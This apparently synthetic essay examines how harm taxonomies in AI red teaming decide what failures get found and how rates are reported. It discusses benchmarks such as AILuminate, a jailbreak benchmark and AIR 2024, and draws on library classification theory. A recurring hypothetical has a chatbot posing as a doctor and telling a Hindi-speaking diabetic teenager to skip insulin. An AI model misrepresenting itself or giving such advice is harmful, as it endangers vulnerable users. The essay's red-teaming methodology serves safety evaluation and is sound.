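# How the design of harm taxonomies shapes what AI red teaming can detect

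## How a harm taxonomy enters a red-team exercise

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour in it. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the players who stood in for the Soviet Union. Computer security later adopted it for people who imitate intruders. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, developers and governments applied the practice to generative models, which produce text, images or sound. A US executive order of 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues call this definition strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which flaws a red team should look for.

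Red teams plan, judge or report their tests using a harm taxonomy, a structured set of categories of harmful behaviour or content, such as violent crime, hate or privacy violations. No team can try every sentence on a chatbot, so the categories steer effort towards some kinds of failure and away from others. If the categories are badly drawn, testers can miss a failure that happens every day.

In a red-team exercise, an attacker, who may be a person or a program, sends a prompt to the target model and receives a response. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort items into classes) or another language model, and is meant to apply a rule called the harm criterion. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce a response the judge counts as a failure, so 30 failures in 1,000 attempts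 give an ASR of 3%.

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, divides red teaming into four stages: assembling a team and setting its objectives, writing and entering the prompts, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. The prompts may imitate an ordinary user, someone bent on misuse, or someone attempting a jailbreak, which means getting round the model's safeguards. Ofcom contrasts red teaming with benchmark tests, which give every model the same predetermined prompts, whereas red teamers tailor their prompts to one model and change them as they go. The distinction is not strict, because many automated red teams use fixed prompt sets. A taxonomy enters both kinds of test in the same ways, which are easier to see in benchmarks because their rules are published more fully.

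In a hypothetical failure, a sixteen-year-old with type 1 diabetes writes to a chatbot in Hindi. The chatbot, posing as a doctor, tells her that she can skip her insulin for a few days, which can be fatal. A red team should catch this kind of reply, but it can miss it at four points: the instructions to the attackers, the prompt set, the judge's criterion and the headings of the report.

### Harm, hazard and policy violation

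*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper follows the definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The chatbot's reply about insulin, which is what the red team would catch, is a hazard. The harm is what happens to the girl's body if she reads the reply, believes it and acts on it, and nobody notices in time.

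*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, requires four elements for an AI harm: an AI system, an entity that suffers the harm, a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link to the system's behaviour. In a harm event the damage has occurred, while in a harm issue it reasonably could but has not. Problems that developers find in testing are harm issues. When a red teamer plays the teenager, no real girl can be hurt, so the exercise can produce at most a harm issue. Measuring how often such replies injure real patients requires other evidence.

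Taxonomies often still mix harms with hazards. Hoffmann and Frase's own list of suggested harm categories includes physical injury and financial loss, but also "detrimental content", which covers misinformation and hate speech. Such content is a hazard on the OECD definition, because it might cause harm but is not itself an injury or loss that a person suffers. An analyst could file the insulin reply under health, by its likely consequence, or under detrimental content, by what it says, so a total across the two headings would add harms to hazards.

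A policy violation is a response that breaks a written rule. Ghosh and colleagues sort responses into violating and nonviolating, and they state that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Version 1.0 of their standard forbids medical advice without a disclaimer, so a correct answer about how to store insulin is a violation if it lacks a warning, even though it helps the person who follows it. Most of what red teams report as harm consists of policy violations. The figures can still be useful, but only to the extent that violations correspond to hazards and those hazards correspond to harm.

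### Instructions and prompts

A harm taxonomy first enters a red-team exercise through the attackers' brief. Ofcom describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers to attack its image-generating features. Snap gave them a list of images to try to produce, initially about a hundred descriptions, drawn from the content its terms of service prohibit. The hackers therefore had little reason to go after anything that was not on the list. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that instructions limit the harms an exercise can surface.

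Suppose the brief for the medical chatbot lists "dangerous health advice" without specifying who is asking or in what language. A tester with half an hour will probably write in English, play an adult, and ask for something flagrant such as a lethal dose, and so may miss the insulin case even though the brief seems to cover it. Leaving the brief open does not reliably solve this. In the six industry exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to the risk areas where harmful output came easily, and areas that took more work may have gone untested.

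Categories also reflect assumptions about the user's motives. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* how Microsoft's AI red team imitates well-meaning users as well as attackers. They observe that most AI safety research assumes an adversary, and they think a harmful answer to an innocent question is probably worse than the same answer to a jailbreak. The girl in the example is not trying to break anything, so a brief organised around misuse (fraud, weapons, extremism) has no obvious category for her case.

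A brief can leave out language in the same way, though it is hard to say in advance how much this matters. ActiveFence, a safety company whose work Ofcom describes, had experts write over 20,000 prompts in seven languages, but Hindi was not one of them. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the safety training had been only in English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This gives some reason to hope that a model that handles insulin properly in English will also do so in Hindi. However, the finding concerns refusals, while the problem with the insulin reply is bad medical advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want further work before anyone extends the finding to languages with less training data.

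The prompt set turns the categories into questions. For AILuminate, MLCommons commissioned two sets of 12,000 prompts each, divided equally among twelve hazard categories. One category, "specialized advice", covers health, financial, legal and electoral advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, so they could include a frightened teenager. Version 1.0 launched only in English, with Hindi among the languages planned for later. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so the set cannot detect a chatbot that starts to pose as a doctor only in the fourth message of a conversation.

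Sometimes a new test omits a whole category that its predecessor covered. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measure how far known jailbreak techniques weaken a model's safeguards. They separate hazards, which are harmful outcomes, from attacks, which are ways of bringing those outcomes about, and testers can combine any attack with any hazard. Their 264 starting prompts, 24 per hazard, cover eleven of AILuminate's twelve categories, leaving out specialized advice. None of the prompts is designed to elicit dangerous medical advice, so the benchmark does not test for the insulin failure, however many attack techniques it applies. They hold that a benchmark meant to inform procurement or regulation must come with an explanation of why each hazard is included or excluded, and what remains uncovered.

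### Categories that arrive with a dataset

Many red teams take most of their prompts from published datasets and adopt the datasets' harm categories with them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 12 people who had created their own datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. The interviewers read each participant's papers and dataset documentation beforehand and asked about particular decisions, which makes the accounts more concrete than general descriptions of method.

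Two of the participants had sampled harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, one to develop a jailbreaking technique and the other to build a dataset for attacks. Another had taken questions from BeaverTails, which sorts them into 14 harm categories, to develop new probing methods. All three worked on new techniques but relied on someone else's idea of harm. Choosing which prompts to keep then narrowed that idea further. One participant kept mostly prompts about illegal activity because this seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer about fake news about celebrities. This participant had ranked some harms above others, but readers could not tell that from the resulting success rate.

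Software also passes categories on. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in real conversations, then kept those whose responses were labelled harmful by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Harms that neither tool had a category for were unlikely to enter the dataset. Another participant used the classifier published with an earlier paper on offensive dialogue, and so adopted that paper's definition of toxicity. If the classifier's developers had hate and violence in mind, it would not flag the insulin reply, which gives false medical advice in a calm and courteous tone.

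Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants who reused a dataset rarely challenged its definitions, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another standard dataset, because their labels did not fit his understanding of the law. Participants also used the inherited categories to measure diversity. One judged a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published risk taxonomy. This reasoning is circular, because a failure that the taxonomy omits cannot lower a score that counts only the taxonomy's categories.

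Teams that create their categories from scratch avoid this problem but face another. One participant, who ran sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque, fixed 22 categories before anyone typed a prompt. Another collected real user exchanges with a chatbot and then grouped them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off between these approaches. Categories fixed beforehand keep the work in line with its goals but may miss harms that nobody expected. Categories drawn from the data can cover unexpected harms, but they are more subjective and less consistent because the researcher decides case by case where an exchange belongs. For the insulin reply, a team with fixed categories might have no category for a false claim to be a doctor, while a team working from data could create one if such an exchange appeared in its logs and someone saw what was wrong with it.

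The study cannot show how common any of this is. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to talk. Large companies may well do better or worse internally. The interviews do show how the problem can arise from ordinary good practice, since several participants reused a dataset so that others could compare their results fairly with earlier work. Participants also tended to assess risk for a generic user without asking whether that user was fifteen or seventy-five, a gap that bears directly on the example.

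### The judge's criterion and the report's headings

Even if a red teamer happens to play the teenager, write in Hindi and receive the reply about insulin, the judge still has to recognise the reply as harmful.

Under version 1.0 of the AILuminate standard, medical advice is acceptable if the response contains a disclaimer anywhere. Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators to check for advice and a disclaimer, and not to evaluate accuracy. If the false doctor closes by suggesting that the girl consult a professional, the reply may well pass. The standard separately forbids calling dangerous activities safe, so an annotator could fail the reply if it declared skipping insulin categorically safe, but that clause would not cover hedged permission. The disclaimer rule lets people without medical training judge responses consistently, but it does so by leaving out accuracy, and this reply is dangerous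 because it is wrong. MLCommons has since revised the procedure. In version 1.4, which Maple and colleagues use, responses are scored for whether they legitimise or enable what the hazard category forbids.

A criterion that depended on accuracy would need judges who can assess it. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge hate speech and explicit sexual content well but are less reliable in medicine, where they think only subject-matter experts can evaluate a response accurately. Judging the insulin reply would therefore require a clinician who reads Hindi. Simpler judges make cruder errors. One practitioner in the interview study used keyword matching as one of three evaluators, knowing that it produced many false positives and false negatives; a list of English danger words will match nothing in a paragraph of Hindi. The same practitioner pointed out that a model may answer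 a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions that endanger nobody. Judges who count any engagement with a forbidden topic will record that answer as a success, while judges who require usable information will not, even if both use the same taxonomy category, such as "weapons".

Whatever the judge records has to go under a heading. AILuminate grades each system by hazard on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, and all four kinds of specialized advice share one grade. A hospital reading that grade cannot tell whether a weak result came from answers about insulin or about polling station hours. Annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, and need not say which. This rule sensibly keeps failures that turn up under a prompt for a different category, but it leaves the prompt's category as the only label on the failure. If a prompt written for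 the privacy category drew out the insulin reply, the failure would presumably count against privacy.

A report that divides a small sample among many narrow headings would look more informative than it is. Maple and colleagues publish overall results for each system and hazard results pooled across systems, but they withhold each system's results on each hazard because they cannot yet attach adequate margins of error. Stating what the team left out takes little effort, and Feffer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that reports identify significant risk areas that the evaluators knowingly did not probe. For the chatbot, a buyer would learn more from a line such as "no testing in Hindi, none with users under 18" than from a more precise success rate.

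Whether a missed failure can be recovered later depends on which of the four places it was missed in. If the headings hide it, the labelled transcript still exists, and an analyst can regroup the data in an afternoon. If the judge misses it, the transcript exists with the wrong label, and a better judge can review it again, at some expense. If the instructions or the prompt set leave it out, there is no transcript, and later analysis of the same data cannot recover the failure. This is a good reason to spend more care on the categories before the exercise than on the tables after it.

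### Finding failures and estimating rates

How much a fault in the taxonomy matters depends on what the exercise is for. Some red teams want a handful of real failures that a developer can examine and fix, while others want a rate, such as how often the model gives dangerous medical advice when people ask for help. Feffer and colleagues, in their bank of questions for organisers, ask at the outset whether an activity should illustrate a few vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. Only the last calls for a rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that one harmful response is not enough to tell how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. When they examined an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

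A search for examples can work even if the exercise is fairly untidy. If each attempt at the insulin failure has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of finding it at least once in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Using 600 prompts instead of 300 makes little difference. Duplicates mostly just waste effort, and someone can read the transcripts to discard a judge's false alarms. But the search will miss the failure if its category is empty, because with no attempts the probability of finding it is zero, however often the model fails in use.

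A rate is more delicate. The overall ASR is a weighted average,

ASR = Σ w_c p_c,

where p_c is the share of attempts in category c that the judge counts as successful and w_c is the share of all attempts that fall in that category. Imagine a model that fails on 2% of attempts in eleven categories and on 40% of attempts in the twelfth, medical advice. With equal numbers of prompts throughout, the ASR is a little over 5%. Leave out medical advice and it is 2%. The model is the same and so is the judge. Duplicates now do harm as well: one participant in the interview study complained that most of the harmful actions he found in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another, and every rewording gives the same weakness another vote. Judging errors in both directions go straight into the number, and nobody can weed them out without going back to the transcripts.

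The two aims are easy to confuse. Twenty of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed saw red teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts, yet attack success rate (ASR) was among the main measures this group used to judge its work. Ofcom notes that red teamers can focus on a type of harm once the model looks weak there. That is the right way to find failures, but it raises the share of attempts that succeed. The resulting ASR measures how productive the search was, not how often a teenager in Lucknow will get bad advice about her insulin. To estimate that, a red team would have to sample the questions such users ask, in the language they use, and have someone judge whether the answers are true.

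## What classification theory requires of a scheme

A red team depends on its categories whether it is collecting examples or estimating a rate. People studied what makes a set of categories sound long before AI. Greek philosophers defined a kind of thing by dividing a broader kind into narrower ones, and twentieth-century librarians adapted the method to classify books. Their rules explain many of the problems with lists of harms, but don't determine which harms to include.

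### The rules of logical division

Logical division splits a class into smaller classes, splits those in turn, and stops after a finite number of steps. Applied to harms, it produces a hierarchical taxonomy, which is a tree in which each category divides into narrower ones and each item has one place. The lowest-level categories are its leaves. Frické (2016), in *Logical division*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), takes four rules from a logic handbook of 1918:

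1. The categories under a heading must exclude one another.
2. Together they must exhaust the heading, leaving nothing out.
3. Each division must use only one principle.
4. Each division must take the smallest step available.

Dividing by a single principle, as the third rule requires, also prevents the overlap that the first rule forbids. If someone divides men into Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists, mixing nationality with occupation, the classes may not overlap at first, but a French artist would belong to two of them. Stock's *Deductive Logic* (1888) treats exclusivity as a consequence of using a single principle, but warns that classes can be exclusive without one. Triangles divide into scalene, isosceles and equiangular without overlap, yet the first two classes concern sides and the third concerns angles. The division works only because a triangle with equal angles always has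 equal sides. Harm categories have no such guarantee, so they may overlap in the next transcript even if they have not in the previous thousand.

Suppose a developer asks its red team to test a chatbot for four categories of harm: hate, minors, misinformation and cyberattack. Each category rests on a different principle. "Hate" describes the content of a response, "minors" the victim, "misinformation" its truth, and "cyberattack" a method of doing damage. The insulin reply belongs under both minors and misinformation, while accurate instructions for poisoning a neighbour, given to an adult, fit none of the four categories.

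If each of the four items on the list is a yes-or-no question about a response, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers. Four put the response in exactly one category, eleven put it in two or more, and one puts it in none. An annotator who has to choose a single label therefore has a clear answer for only a quarter of the combinations, though the combinations will not be equally common and some may never occur.

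Choosing one principle does not always fix this. A team might sort responses by the kind of damage they could do, but skipping insulin could cause both bodily and financial damage by putting the girl in hospital and leaving her family with the bill. For Frické, a single principle is any simple principle that guarantees exclusivity. The user's age in years meets that standard, but the kind of damage meets it only if the team adds a rule, such as filing each response under its most serious consequence.

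Exhaustiveness is harder to secure, because outside mathematics nobody can prove that a list is complete. Frické's example is the division of vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, which looks complete but omits amphibians. The only sure method is to name one class and put everything else in its negative, as in "medical advice" and "not medical advice". Repeating this quickly becomes absurd, as when the logician Stanley Jevons imagined dividing the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex, then not-Middlesex into Surrey and not-Surrey, and so on. But Stock points out that every ordinary list is a shortened version of such a chain, and that the chain should formally end in a negative term to hold whatever turns up later. In a harm taxonomy that term is usually "other", which gives every failure a place but doesn't help an attacker decide what to try.

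The fourth rule forbids skipping levels, such as going straight from "harmful responses" to "wrong advice about insulin". If the scheme has "medical advice" and "medication" in between, an analyst who finds only three insulin failures can pool them with other medication errors, because anything in a narrow category also belongs to the broader ones above it.

Biologists gave up dividing living things this way in the nineteenth century, because members of a species often share many traits without any single trait being common to all. Frické thinks the method works best on artificial classes that people devise for a purpose, such as income bands for taxpayers. Most harm categories are artificial in this sense, so their designers can make them follow the rules by defining them carefully. This is harder with a word like "hate", which people already use for a loose family of things.

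### Listing classes and building them

An enumerative classification lists every class in advance, while a faceted classification lists only the parts that the classifier combines into classes. Each facet describes an item in one respect, independently of the other facets. Frické gives the example of a jeweller who sorts rings by price and, separately, by gemstone. This produces two trees, and each ring goes in one leaf of each.

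A faceted scheme can be much shorter than an enumerative one. Suppose a library holds books on the history of 5 sciences in 20 countries and 10 periods. An enumerative scheme with a class for every combination needs 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 entries, while a faceted scheme needs 5 + 20 + 10 = 35 terms and a rule for joining them.

S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972), an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, made this into a general method. The information scientist Birger Hjørland writes in *Facet analysis*, another entry in the ISKO encyclopedia, that Ranganathan got the idea from Meccano, a construction toy he saw in a London shop in 1924. Ranganathan thought enumeration could work for a closed body of knowledge. But knowledge keeps growing, and nobody can list new branches that are "unknowable at present". With a stock of parts, a librarian can build a class for a new subject as soon as the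 first book about it arrives.

Ranganathan held that five facets were enough to describe the subject of any document: personality, matter, energy, space and time. Hjørland's *Facet, facet analysis and the facet-analytic paradigm in knowledge organization (KO)* (2008) describes personality as the distinguishing characteristic of a subject. Matter is the material it may be made of, and energy is any action that occurs with respect to it. For a book on the repair of wooden bridges in nineteenth-century Japan, the personality would be bridges, the matter wood, the energy repair, the space Japan and the time the nineteenth century.

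Otto Kaiser had worked along these lines before him. According to Hudon, in *Facet*, Kaiser built an indexing language from three categories (concrete things, processes and countries) at the end of the nineteenth century. Hudon also finds that the word "facet" has never had a settled meaning, and that people now use it for anything from a database field to a fundamental category of thought.

In Britain, the Classification Research Group took up Ranganathan's method in the 1950s. In its 1955 manifesto, the group rejected every existing scheme as unsatisfactory in some way and called for faceted classification as the basis of all information retrieval. One member, Brian Vickery, found Ranganathan's five facets too few for science and technology and proposed thirteen, among them substance, property, process, agent and "object of action". He required each facet to come from a single characteristic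 of division, so that its terms exclude one another. The classical rules therefore still apply within each facet, but terms from different facets can be combined.

This repairs the developer's list of four harms. Hate is one value in a facet for content, minors one value in a facet for the victim's age, misinformation one value in a facet for accuracy, and cyberattack one value in a facet for method. The developer had taken one value from each of four facets and treated them as alternatives. A faceted description of the insulin reply might look like this:

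| Facet | Value for the insulin reply |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Bodily injury |
| Subject | Medication |
| Accuracy | False |
| User's age | Under 18 |
| Language | Hindi |
| Role the chatbot claims | Doctor |

A cell is a combination of values, one from each facet. The reply belongs to a single cell, and nobody had to choose between classifying it as misinformation and classifying it as harm to a minor.

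Choosing facets still takes judgement. In the example, Vickery's thirteen categories cover the chatbot (agent), the girl (object of action) and insulin (substance). They have no obvious place for the language of the conversation or for whether the advice is true, so harm seems to need some categories of its own. Vanda Broughton, an editor of the Bliss classification, a large faceted scheme for libraries, thought Vickery's list sufficient for almost all fields but allowed that some need extra categories, such as genre in literature.

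### Citation order

A printed book can stand on only one shelf, so even a library with a faceted scheme has to put its facets in order, which librarians call the citation order. A history library that divides by country and then by period keeps French history together but scatters books on the eighteenth century across the building. Dividing by period first would keep those books together but scatter French history. The reference page *Principles of division* quotes Broughton, who calls the scattered properties "distributed relatives".

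Anyone who draws a tree of harms makes the same choice, often without noticing. One tree might place the insulin reply at the end of this path:

bodily injury → medication → users under 18 → Hindi

Another might use the same four respects in a different order:

users under 18 → Hindi → bodily injury → medication

A scheme that divides cases in four respects can apply them in 24 different orders. The first path suits a clinician who wants to see every wrong answer about medication in one place, but a child-safety team using that tree would have to collect its cases from every kind of harm and every subject. The second path puts the children's cases together but separates a teenager's insulin question from the same question asked by her mother.

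Scattering related items across categories makes library users walk further, but in a red-team report it can hide a pattern altogether. For example, a test might have twelve harm categories with 100 prompts each, and 20 prompts in each category might imitate a child. If the model fails on two child prompts in every category and on no other prompts, a report with one line per category shows a 2% failure rate in each, which looks like a mild problem spread evenly. Grouped by age, the same results show failures on 24 of the 240 child prompts, or 10%, and on none of the other 960.

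If a database of results includes the age, an analyst can regroup the results by any facet and in any order. Hjørland notes Broughton's view that the order of facets matters less in digital systems, though it still matters wherever items have to appear in sequence. A report's headings appear in sequence, and most readers will see only the order its author chose.

Some evidence from libraries suggests that entering a topic in only one place makes documents harder to find. In the first Cranfield experiments, which compared systems for finding documents, the faceted scheme performed worse than the others. When the experimenters entered each topic in several places, its success rate rose to 83%, and Vickery concluded that faceted schemes were no less efficient than the other systems. The improvement suggests that single entry, and not only the facets, contributed to the poor performance, although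 finding a document is a rather different task from finding a pattern of failures.

Logic does not determine which order to use. Jack Mills, another librarian who worked on the Bliss classification, called the decision "extralogical" and recommended putting the end product of a subject first and the means of producing it later. He nonetheless considers faceted classification the only viable form for making the location of information as predictable as possible (Mills, 2004, *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval*). Hjørland complains that writers in this tradition speak of a "helpful order" without explaining how to find out which order helps a given group of users. A red team can find this out more easily than a public library can, because it can ask the people who will act on its report.

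### Logic, evidence and purpose

Hjørland's larger objection is that facet analysis is a rationalist method, in which the classifier arrives at categories mainly by reasoning about terms, with little guidance on how to use observation or the history of the field. He compares this with chemistry, where water is written as H₂O, a combination of two elements that nobody could discover by thinking about the word "water". People once believed that the elements were earth, air, fire and water, and a faceted scheme built on those four would have been logical but useless to a modern chemist.

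The same could happen with harms. Designers can think of possible facets on their own, but they need evidence to know which ones matter. Whether to include "role the chatbot claims" depends on whether patients are more likely to follow bad advice from a supposed doctor, which researchers would have to find out by studying patients. Whether to include "language" depends on whether models behave differently in Hindi.

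Hjørland also questions the assumption that a part keeps its meaning in every combination. Advice to skip a vitamin for a few days is harmless, but the same advice about insulin can be fatal, so a team cannot rate "skipping a dose" and "medication" separately and add the ratings. He also doubts that every new subject is a new combination of old parts. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, he argues that new theories bring new concepts, which neither faceted nor enumerative schemes can anticipate. A user's emotional dependence on a chatbot may be a new harm of this kind, because it is hard to describe by combining the topics, targets and languages that a scheme for moderating social media posts would contain.

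Facet analysis partly answers this. Vickery wrote in 1959 that classifiers could not fix their categories in advance and had to start from the literature of the subject. Hjørland replies that Vickery never explained how to find categories in that literature. But he grants that arranging terms logically makes missing ones easier to notice, and concludes that the logical approach should be combined with empirical, historical and pragmatic methods. That seems right for harms too. Writing out the facets of the insulin reply prompts a designer to ask about Hindi and about age, even if only testing can show whether the answers matter.

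The right classification also depends on its purpose. In *Purposefulness of classification*, a reply to a 2025 paper in which Claudio Gnoli defends the possibility of an all-purpose classification, Hjørland describes asking master's students to suggest ways of classifying themselves. They proposed sex, nationality, age, favourite food and blood type, among others, until one objected that it depended on the purpose. Hjørland agrees, and holds that a scheme presented as serving all purposes equally in fact favours some of them. He also holds that some schemes plainly work better than others for a given purpose. An engineer wants to know which safeguard failed, a clinician which medical error occurred, and a regulator which law the response may have broken. A faceted record can serve all three, but only if its designer considered all three needs beforehand.

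Bowker and Star (1999) reach a related conclusion in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classifications used in medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa. Much like the logicians, they describe an ideal system as one that applies consistent principles, has mutually exclusive categories and is complete. No working system they examined met these requirements, and they doubt that any could. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments and hospitals use to record illness and death, mixes at least four principles, and its categories overlap.

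That classification is still useful, so a scheme can break the rules and have value. But a missing category is a bigger problem in red teaming than in medicine. A doctor filling in a patient's record has to enter a category even if none fits well, so the case is still recorded. If a red team's brief has no category for a harm, the team may never test for it and so have no transcript to classify.

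Bowker and Star's main argument is that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". In an example from their history of mortality records, a British table for 1650 simply counted seven people who had starved. By 1930 the international classification treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. The newer categories drew attention to possible blame for a child's death and away from possible blame for an adult's. In the chatbot case, the heading "misinformation" shows that the advice was false but hides that the patient was sixteen, while "minors" does the opposite.

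Bowker and Star consider this unavoidable and not in itself wrong, though they call it dangerous. They recommend examining what current categories hide and designing schemes that people can rearrange later. Facets make rearrangement easier but do not remove the problem, because any aspect the designer left out stays hidden however the others are arranged.

### Literary warrant and its counterpart for harms

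In library classification, a subject gets a class only if books about it exist. *Literary Warrant* (Barité, 2018) traces this rule to E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, who argued for it in 1911. Chemists recognise gold as an element, but a classification of books needs no class for gold if nobody has written a book about it. The number of works required varies. The editors of the Dewey Decimal Classification consider a new subdivision when they find twenty or more works on a topic, while the Library of Congress creates a subject heading when a distinct topic first appears in a work it is cataloguing.

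The rule bases a scheme on something other than the designer's own ideas, which answers part of Hjørland's complaint. But the scheme also inherits the gaps in the collection. Barité reports that the Library of Congress does not collect systematically in medicine or agriculture, and that critics have found a strong American, white, male and Protestant bias in its categories. One thesaurus of information science had an entry for the Netherlands but none for Portugal or Romania, because the publications it was based on had not discussed them.

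For harms, several kinds of evidence could serve as the collection. Records of actual injuries are the closest match to Hulme's books. But they contain only the cases in which somebody noticed the harm and connected it with a chatbot, and the girl's doctors might never learn why she stopped taking insulin. An unreleased system also has no injuries to record.

Conversation logs would supply what librarians call user warrant, which rests on what people ask for. Wilfrid Lancaster argued in 1977 that user warrant could be more valuable than literary warrant. Logs could show that teenagers ask about insulin in Hindi, though somebody would still have to recognise that an answer was wrong. Laws and company policies provide what Hjørland calls policy warrant. The list that Snap gave its hackers had policy warrant, and it covered only what the people who wrote the terms of service had foreseen.

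According to *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)*, the Classification Research Group drew on the terminology of a field rather than the titles of its books. A red team does the equivalent when it reuses the categories of published datasets, and it inherits their gaps.

Professional knowledge best supports the insulin case. Clinicians know that stopping insulin can kill a patient with type 1 diabetes, which justifies a category for dangerous medication advice before any chatbot has given it. Hulme's rule is too strict for harms this grave. A library loses little by waiting for twenty books on a subject before creating a class for it, but a developer using the same threshold would add the category only after twenty patients had been injured. A reasonable policy would let frequency justify categories for common, minor harms and expert judgement justify those for rare, severe ones.

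A red team's own past results are a poor substitute for any of these. Its transcripts depend on what its brief covers, whereas publishers bring out books regardless of what a library's catalogue contains. Few failures under a heading may mean only that few people tried. Barité suggests that a library can treat a term as obsolete when new works on it stop appearing for a reasonable period. If a red team dropped "medication" after a year without failures, the safeguards might be the reason there were none, and the team would then have no way of noticing if the next model lacked them.

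## Hierarchical taxonomies and how finely they divide harm

Even with evidence that a harm is worth testing for, a team must still decide how broad its category should be. The team could file the insulin reply under harmful advice, medical advice, or advice to stop a medicine that the patient needs to survive. In a hierarchical taxonomy, this choice of granularity, or how finely the taxonomy divides harm, affects how many prompts test each kind of harm and how many different failures are combined in one figure.

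### Two trees in use

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has a shallow tree. Ghosh and colleagues sort its twelve hazard categories into three groups:

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
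| Contextual | Specialized advice; sexual content |

Contextual hazards are harmful in some settings and harmless in others, so a developer may leave them out where they don't matter. The groups can overlap because "physical" and "nonphysical" describe the kind of harm, while "contextual" describes the setting. The insulin reply could kill the girl, but it counts as a contextual hazard because it is specialized advice. Someone checking whether a chatbot puts people in physical danger would miss it if they read only the results for physical hazards.

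An earlier version of the tree had more levels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) listed thirteen categories, seven of which had tests. Nonviolent crimes, for example, had a subcategory for trade in illegal or highly regulated items, which was divided into dangerous substances, dangerous weapons, prohibited wildlife and fake goods. Elections had a separate category, which version 1.0 merged into specialized advice.

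The AIR 2024 taxonomy is much finer. Its designers worked upwards from documents, as *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains. They read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, along with 16 company policies, and extracted every risk that the texts named. They then grouped similar risks together, and grouped the groups, until they had four levels with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The insulin reply would sit at the end of this path:

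system and operational risks → operational misuse → advice in heavily regulated industries → medical and pharmaceutical advice

The 314 leaves vary widely in breadth. Harassment is split into eleven, including bullying, intimidation, humiliation, trolling and cursing, while a single leaf covers all of medicine and pharmacy. The designers gave a risk its own leaf if a policy named it, and acceptable-use policies use many different terms for harassment, though no single company's policy named more than six of the eleven. The number of leaves under a heading therefore reflects how policies describe harm, and is a poor guide to how many different things can go wrong there.

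The branches also differ in size. System and operational risks have 38 leaves, content safety 79, societal risks 52, and legal and rights-related risks 145. Most of the 145 are in effect cells from two faceted grids, each listed as a separate leaf. One grid combines 20 protected characteristics, such as caste and pregnancy status, with three kinds of discriminatory activity to produce 60 leaves. The other combines types of sensitive data with ways of violating privacy to produce 72. A team that gave each leaf the same number of prompts would use 42% of them on privacy and discrimination and about 0.3% on medical advice.

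### Quotas, totals and stable headings

A team using a hierarchical taxonomy can set a quota of prompts for each category at one level. MLCommons bought most of AILuminate's prompts from three suppliers and required an even spread over the twelve hazards and over two kinds of user. Naive users ask outright for something hazardous, while knowledgeable users offer a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each set of 12,000 prompts has 1,000 per hazard, a quota that is easy to specify in a contract and check. But the published requirements set no quotas below the hazard level, so they don't specify how many of the 1,000 prompts on specialized advice should concern health, tax or voting, or how many of the health prompts should concern medicines.

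Because each prompt has one place in the tree, results also add up without double counting. AILuminate's score for a hazard is the percentage of responses to that hazard's prompts that violate the standard, and its overall score is the percentage across all prompts. Most grades are based on comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small open models. For example, "Good" means a score between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%.

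A system with eleven violating responses in 12,000 would earn an overall grade of Excellent. If all eleven came from specialized advice, its violation rate for that hazard would be 1.1%, eleven times the threshold for Excellent. A careful reader would notice this from the separate grade for specialized advice.

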